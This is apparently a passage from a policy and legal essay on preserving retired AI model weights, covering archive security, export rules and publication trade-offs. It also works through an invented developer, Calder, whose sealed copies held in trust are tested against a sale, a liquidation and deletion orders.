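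Freedom-of-information laws create another difficulty for public archives. According to guidance from The National Archives in Britain, private collections that belong to a public archive probably fall under those laws, while collections held for a private owner may not. A gift therefore protects a copy from withdrawal better than a deposit does, but exposes it more to disclosure requests. Exemptions cover trade secrets and confidential information, but under the Scottish form the library alone decides whether one applies. A private nonprofit would usually avoid the problem.

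No archive can promise to keep a copy confidential if a court orders its release. Boston College collected interviews with former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland on the understanding that each would stay secret until the speaker died. In 2012 a federal appeals court refused to block subpoenas that British authorities had requested for some of the interviews. The archive's contract should require it to warn the developer of any demand for the copy and to contest the demand where the law allows.

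Ordinary archives are not secure enough to hold a readable copy of a frontier model. In October 2023 criminals broke into the British Library's computer systems, copied about 600 gigabytes of data and damaged its servers so badly that some services stayed offline for months. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states, and few libraries would reach the upper levels.

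Encryption makes this problem more manageable, because a thief who copies the files also needs three key shares to read them. The danger is greatest when the holders combine their shares and decrypt the model. They should do this only in a facility about as secure as the developer's, which the archive will probably have to rent or borrow.

### Sending a copy abroad

Keeping copies in several countries protects them from a single government or disaster, but it may require an export license. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 note from the law firm Cooley, reports that lawmakers are examining the movement of weights across borders and calls the possible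 restrictions "highly dynamic".

A developer should check export rules at each delivery, and the contract should let the archive keep a copy in the United States if a new control blocks export. Sanctions and restrictions on particular recipients or uses can apply even when no rule covers model weights specifically.

Under the general export regulations, storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, no third party can decrypt it, and it stays out of certain countries. A sealed copy of the weights might qualify if American holders kept all the key shares, but dividing the key among outsiders makes it harder to claim that no third party can decrypt the copy. If export controls covered the weights, sending enough key shares abroad to open the copy could require the same permission as sending the weights themselves.

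Foreign staff raise a similar issue. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. This rule is unlikely to affect an archivist who handles only encrypted files, but the archive should check whether it applies before a foreign researcher uses the decrypted model.

### How archives fail

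An archive of weights that depends on one developer or donor can close if that supporter dies or stops paying, as a museum can. Living Computers, a Seattle museum that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen created, closed in 2020, two years after his death. In 2024 his estate said the museum would not reopen and put some of its historic machines up for auction.

Larger institutions are also vulnerable. According to a Software Heritage report, the archive's advisers are still working on the legal structure and sustainable finances it needs to become fully independent. Its staff at Inria run both the main copy in France and a second copy on Microsoft's cloud, so a mistake or a funding cut at Inria could affect both. Mirrors run by separate organizations offer better protection, and Software Heritage's *Beyond Stargate* announces a new one in Spain.

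If an archive becomes insolvent, files it owns may pass to its creditors, so the deed should have the archive hold them as trustee. An escrow agent usually doesn't own the deposit, but if it becomes insolvent, the files could still be left on a rented server that nobody is paying for. The contract should name a replacement who can collect the encrypted copy immediately.

Files can also survive after people lose the means to read them. In 1986 the BBC recorded a survey of British life on special videodiscs, and within about fifteen years hardly any working equipment could play them. Engineers recovered the contents by imitating the old machine in software. An archive of model weights should test the complete package occasionally, but testing a sealed copy means opening it. As a compromise, the archive could test the software every few years with a small public model of the same design, and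 open the sealed weights only after a major change.

### Publishing the weights

Once enough people have downloaded a model's weights, no buyer, trustee or lender can delete every copy. Publishing the weights also avoids the cost of guards and key holders. A commercial developer may be willing to publish a model it has replaced, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025.

A public copy can still disappear, because the hosting company can remove it and an unpopular model may have no other complete copies. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, limits a single file to 50 gigabytes, according to its *Hub documentation*. A two-terabyte model therefore needs at least forty files, and losing one could make the rest useless. A developer that publishes a model should also give a complete copy to an archive.

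Publishing the weights ends trade secret protection and makes a license difficult to enforce against anonymous users. It could also eliminate nearly all of a retired model's sale price, while depositing a sealed copy may reduce the price only slightly. If the developer was close to insolvency when it released the weights, a bankruptcy trustee could not retrieve them from the public but might sue the directors who approved the release. Any lender with a security interest in the weights should consent before they are published.

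The greater drawback is that nobody can correct a mistake. Users can train a model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if it later proves to help people build weapons or attack computer networks. An old model may also reveal weaknesses in the developer's newer ones. If the weights contain memorized personal information, a deletion order won't remove every copy. People who want a model preserved for its own sake have another reason to object, since they would lose any say in how others treat it.

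Supporters of publication can argue that releasing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one, which is a good reason to release many older models. But the comparison has to include what a model can do after further training, and testers can miss abilities that users later discover. A sealed copy is the better choice for a recent frontier model because publication can't be undone, and the holders could still publish the model in 2040.

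If publication is delayed, the people with power to publish may never act. To prevent this, the deed can set a date on which the archive must publish the weights unless the panel finds in writing that publication would still add a serious danger. If the panel objects, it should have to review its decision every five years.

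## A combined arrangement tested against a sale and a liquidation

A developer that wants to preserve a model's weights without publishing them can give sealed copies to a charitable trust, pay for their upkeep, and separately restrict what happens to the copy it keeps. The case below follows such an arrangement at Calder, an invented developer, from the first board meeting to a liquidation. The assumptions in this table are also invented.

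| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Developer | Calder, a Delaware corporation with $900 million of assets and $400 million of debts |
| Models | Five retired models of 2 terabytes each, including their software |
| Recipient | An independent Delaware trustee with no staff or other business ("the Trust") |
| Sealed copies | Three of each model, with three unrelated American custodians: 15 copies, 30 terabytes |
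| Term | Fifty years, with access for approved researchers after twenty-five |
| Sale value of the models | $15 million with no outside copies, $14.5 million with sealed ones |
| Lender | Calder owes it $60 million, secured on everything Calder owns |
| Running cost | $60,000 a year before inflation: $8,280 for storage, $50,000 for security, audits and restarts, $1,720 for fees |
| Other companies' rights | None in any of the models |

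### Eight steps

The order matters. If Calder delivered the copies first and asked its lender afterward, it might already be in default.

1. **Board approval.** Calder's directors sign a resolution, and its finance chief signs a statement of what the company owns and owes. Delaware law expressly lets corporations give to charitable, scientific and educational causes. Without the resolution, a later owner could argue that whoever signed the deed had no authority. Without the statement, the Trust might have to reconstruct Calder's finances years later to defend the gift.
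2. **Lender consent.** The lender releases the 15 copies and the money for their upkeep from its security interest, and accepts the restrictions on Calder's own copy. If Calder skips this step, the lender's rights may follow the copies to the Trust.
3. **Deed.** Calder and the Trust sign a deed under which the Trust holds the copies and the money on charitable trust, and not as its own property. The Wedgwood museum had no such wording. Without it, the trustee's own creditors could claim the collection. The deed also appoints an enforcer who is independent of Calder.
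4. **License.** Calder signs as owner of the trade secrets, and the Trust countersigns. The license is irrevocable, binds anyone who later acquires the secrets, and covers storage, checking and eventual research. Without it, the Trust would own encrypted files but have no clear right to keep the secrets inside them.
5. **Deposit.** An auditor runs each model at Calder and compares its answers with saved ones, since the live services have closed. Calder encrypts each model with a separate key, making the three encrypted files different from one another. It divides each key among five institutions, including itself, any three of which can recover it. The Trust signs a contract with each custodian, and each key holder signs for its shares. If Calder only promised to deliver the files later, the Trust might end up with a claim for damages and no models.
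6. **Fingerprints.** The auditor signs and publishes twenty: one for each unencrypted model and one for each encrypted copy. Without them, nobody could prove that a custodian had damaged or replaced a file.
7. **Funding.** Calder pays the Trust $2 million, and the Trust signs a receipt and an investment policy. Without the money, the Trust could lose the files over an unpaid bill, just as a bankrupt developer could.
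8. **First check.** Each custodian produces 460 randomly chosen blocks from each of its copies, about 28 megabytes across the whole collection, and the Trust signs a report. Three key holders also meet in a secure facility to decrypt and start one model. If they skip this, they may discover that the tokenizer is missing only after the engineers who could supply it have left.

### How large the fund must be

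A fund that has to last indefinitely can spend only what it earns above inflation. The endowment is therefore the annual cost divided by the real return:

$60,000 ÷ 0.03 = $2,000,000

The next table repeats the calculation with a lower return and doubled costs. In the last two columns, the Trust pays its bills at the end of each year and may spend capital as well as income.

| Annual cost | Real return | Needed to last indefinitely | Needed for fifty years | How long $2 million lasts |
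|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 3% | $2 million | $1.54 million | Indefinitely |
| $60,000 | 2% | $3 million | $1.89 million | 55 years |
| $120,000 | 3% | $4 million | $3.09 million | 23 years |
| $120,000 | 2% | $6 million | $3.77 million | 20 years |

Calder's $2 million would still cover the fifty-year term if returns fell to 2 percent, but not if costs doubled. The Trust should therefore get firm quotes for security and auditing before it turns to its investments. It also needs some margin for early losses, because if markets fell by a third just after the gift, the remaining $1.33 million would have to earn 4.5 percent to support the same spending indefinitely.

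If money runs short, the Trust should cut restarts before copies. Dropping one custodian would save only $2,760 a year in storage and leave the models noticeably less safe.

### Protecting the copy Calder keeps

Calder still has unencrypted copies of the five models, which engineers could restart far more easily than the sealed copies. A new owner could delete the unencrypted copies without involving the Trust. To prevent this, Calder should adopt four company-level terms while its founders still control the votes.

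Shareholders could put a ban on deleting the set into Calder's charter. In Delaware, the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes can normally remove such a provision. The charter can set a higher threshold, which shareholders can lower only by meeting it. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes such a threshold in Anthropic's 2024 charter, which the company has since amended. From November 2025, changing the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special shares would have required approval from 75 percent of the board, plus either 85 percent of the general vote or specified majorities in three separate groups of shareholders.

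A buyer that owns every voting share can meet any voting threshold for amending the charter. Shareholders of an English company can normally change its articles with 75 percent of the votes. A charter also does little against someone who buys only the weights. Under section 124 of the Delaware corporation statute, a transfer is not invalid just because the company lacked the power to make it, although a shareholder can ask a court to stop it beforehand.

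Calder could also become a **public benefit corporation** and include preserving its retired models in its stated purpose. That would give sympathetic directors a reason to keep the files, but it would hardly restrain unsympathetic ones. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), directors must balance the stated purpose against profit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. A board that deleted old models to save money could claim it had struck that balance.

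The purpose is also easy to change, because since 2020 Delaware has let an ordinary majority of shareholders amend or drop it. Willison compared Anthropic's charters and found that the 2021 purpose referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. That change did no obvious harm, but Calder's shareholders could remove a reference to old models in the same way. Anthropic still treats its purpose as a backstop. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone who did not share the company's mission acquired the special shares.

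A **special share** held by the Trust would be stronger. Calder would need the Trust's consent to delete or transfer its set, and a buyer of all the ordinary shares could not outvote a separate class. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would harm the class's special rights, but a company can sometimes eliminate those rights through a merger instead. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on such a merger because their charter expressly covered changes made by merger, so Calder's charter should cover them too. In England, changing the rights of a class normally requires that class's consent.

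The Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share in Anthropic does not carry a veto of this kind. It carries the power to elect directors and a right to advance notice of certain actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among those actions, but a retired model might not be capable enough to count. The 2024 charter required five days' notice for a transfer of half the voting power. That is barely enough time to hire a lawyer, so Calder should give sixty days' notice.

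Calder also has to decide what happens when the holder of the share does not vote. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if Anthropic's founders cannot reach a majority, their special share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shares. At Calder, the same default would give the buyer the veto, so a failure to vote by the Trust should count as refusal.

Special shares can expire, too. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins if the body holding the founders' share has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic then redeems the founders' and employees' special shares without payment when the transition ends. Calder's share should last the full fifty years. Calder should also publish every agreement that affects the share. loops points out that Anthropic's charter requires the Long-Term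 Benefit Trust's consent to convert its share, but the agreement governing that trust is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether shareholders have another way to remove it.

The last protection is a **buyer-assumption clause** in a contract with the Trust. Calder promises not to transfer its set unless the buyer first agrees in writing to the same preservation duty and to require it of the next buyer. The clause should cover mergers, transfers within a corporate group and exclusive licenses, since Calder could otherwise use them to avoid it. Calder's shareholders cannot amend this contract without the Trust's agreement.

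Calder can still break the arrangement by selling its set of weights to a buyer that has not signed. A Delaware statute allows companies to restrict share transfers, and Anthropic (2026) warned investors in February, before its listing, that any transfer of its shares without board approval was void. No similar statute covers weights, so Calder's sale would probably be valid.

| Protection | Share purchase | Asset sale | Liquidation | Order to delete |
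|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter ban | Fails if the buyer has enough votes | A shareholder may stop the sale beforehand | Does not bind the buyer | Gives way |
| Benefit purpose | The buyer can amend it | Directors can weigh it and still sell | Does not bind the buyer | Gives way |
| Special share | Holds if it covers mergers | Blocks a sale if the Trust learns of it in time | The bankruptcy trustee can sell without the Trust's vote | Gives way |
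| Buyer-assumption clause | Still binds Calder | Binds a buyer that signs | The bankruptcy trustee can reject it | Gives way, after Calder contests the order |
| Sealed copies in trust | Hold | Hold | Hold, unless a court undoes the gift | Hold only if the order does not reach the Trust |

If the arrangement also let the Trust veto a bankruptcy filing, a court might refuse to enforce the veto. In *In re Intervention Energy Holdings* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce one that a lender had obtained along with a single ownership unit. Other courts have been more willing to enforce vetoes held by genuine investors, but the Trust has invested nothing in Calder.

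### A share purchase in year three

Each of the four events starts from the completed arrangement, and none follows from another.

In year three, a buyer acquires all of Calder's ordinary shares and replaces the board. The new directors want to close the account that stores the retired models. The contract still binds Calder, and the Trust's special share gives it a separate right to object. The Trust can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop the deletion if it learns of the plan in time. Calder should therefore have agreed to prove each month that it still holds the files.

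The buyer also gains control of Calder's key shares, but one share of each key is not enough to open the sealed copies or to block the other four holders.

The buyer might instead offer the Trust $500,000 to give up its rights over Calder's set. That would pay for more than eight years of upkeep. Because the Trust itself holds three good copies of every model, it could reasonably accept, but it should first ask for the latest version of the software.

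### An asset sale to a hostile buyer

Suppose Calder needs cash and agrees to sell the five models, with their trade secrets, for $14.5 million. The buyer refuses to take on the preservation duty and wants every other copy destroyed. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote on an asset sale only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, so Calder's ordinary shareholders would probably have no say. The Trust would have a say through its special share and its contract, and it could seek an injunction before the sale closes.

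If Calder conceals the sale, the Trust may find out only after the buyer has deleted Calder's set. It would then be left with a claim for damages against Calder, and perhaps one against the buyer.

The buyer would next demand that the Trust erase its sealed copies, but the Trust would have good grounds to refuse. Under the federal trade secrets statute, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it improperly, or by disclosing or using it without consent. The Trust received the files with Calder's consent and is only storing them. Its license also covers later research, and Calder could not sell the buyer more rights than it still had. If the weights are protected by copyright, federal law protects a written nonexclusive license that the owner signed before transferring the copyright. The Trust should therefore keep the signed original of its license somewhere secure.

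### A liquidation in year five

Calder files for Chapter 7 in year five. Its own set of models enters the bankruptcy estate, and the bankruptcy trustee can sell it without asking Calder's shareholders or the holder of the special share. The trustee can also reject the buyer-assumption clause, so the highest bidder will probably be free to delete the set.

The Trust's copies stay outside the estate because Calder gave them away. The Trust should still appear in court, choose to keep its license under section 365(n), and ask for an order stating that the license survives the sale.

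The bankruptcy trustee may also examine the gift. After five years, the main risk is the six-year lookback period that may apply if Calder owes federal taxes. The finance chief's statement would then be useful as evidence of solvency. Calder was plainly solvent, with $900 million of assets and $400 million of debts, and a gift worth at most $2.5 million did not change that.

### The same liquidation, 18 months after the gift

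A gift made 18 months before the filing falls within the federal look-back period, but a challenge would probably fail because, under the balance sheet assumed so far, Calder was in no financial trouble when it made the gift.

Now assume Calder had only $410 million of assets on the day of the gift and knew it could not pay computing bills due the next year. The bankruptcy trustee could claim the $2 million in cash and the $500,000 by which the sealed copies reduced the models' sale value. The cash claim is strong because Calder received nothing for the money. Repaying the cash would empty the fund, leaving the Trust nothing to settle the other claim. The court might then order the Trust to return the copies.

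The result is much better if the $2 million came from Calder's founders personally or from a foundation. Calder's creditors would have no claim to that money, and the Trust could pay $500,000 from the fund to keep the copies. The remaining $1.5 million would cover about 47 years at the original cost and a 3 percent return. A developer whose finances are at all doubtful should therefore donate only the files and find another donor for the money.

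The Trust can also prepay its custodians. Ten years of storage for all 15 copies costs $82,800 at the assumed prices. The bankruptcy trustee generally cannot recover that money from custodians who accepted it in good faith for real services, though the Trust itself might have to repay the same amount. Even then, the files would remain in storage during the dispute.

### An order to delete

In the last hypothetical event, a federal court finds that Calder trained one of the five models on unlawfully obtained data and orders Calder, its successors and anyone acting with them to destroy that model. Calder has to delete its own copy. The Trust might fall outside the order because it received its copies earlier and makes its own decisions. But the claimant could also sue the Trust, or ask the court to make Calder direct the Trust to delete its copies, as the FTC required Rite Aid to do with third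 parties.

Courts can order deletion at short notice. UA.News' *Dutch court orders JLR to destroy documents seized from BYD* describes a ruling of November 11, 2026, in a dispute between two carmakers. The court gave JLR 24 hours to destroy digital files, with a fine of €50,000 for each hour of delay, up to €500,000. JLR had a further 24 hours to supply outside confirmation. On those terms, the Trust would reach the maximum fine ten hours after the deadline. The deed should name a lawyer who can ask for a postponement the same day without waiting for a meeting.

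If the order stands, the Trust can make all three copies of the model unreadable by having three of the five key holders destroy their shares of its key. Calder gave each model a separate key because, with one key for the whole collection, the same step would make all five models unreadable.

The Trust can avoid one kind of deletion order by refusing to store training data. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. An archive that accepted pirated copies to make its record of a model more complete could infringe copyright just by keeping them.

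An order to stop using a model would be much easier for the Trust to follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs on a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. Nobody runs a sealed copy, so the Trust could obey such an order and keep the files, unless the court also prohibited storage.

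| Event | Calder's own copy | The Trust's sealed copies | Who can enforce | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Survives if the Trust acts in time | Survive | The Trust, against Calder | Contract and special share |
| Asset sale | Probably lost once the sale closes | Survive | The Trust, against Calder before closing and in defense of its copies afterward | Contract and special share, then ownership and license |
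| Liquidation in year five | Probably lost | Survive | The Trust, in the bankruptcy court | Ownership outside the estate, and section 365(n) |
| Liquidation 18 months after the gift, Calder already in trouble | Probably lost | Survive if the Trust can pay for the lost value | The bankruptcy trustee, against the Trust | Section 548 |
| Order to delete one model | That model lost, four survive | That model lost if the order reaches the Trust, four survive | The claimant or regulator that obtained the order | The court's order |
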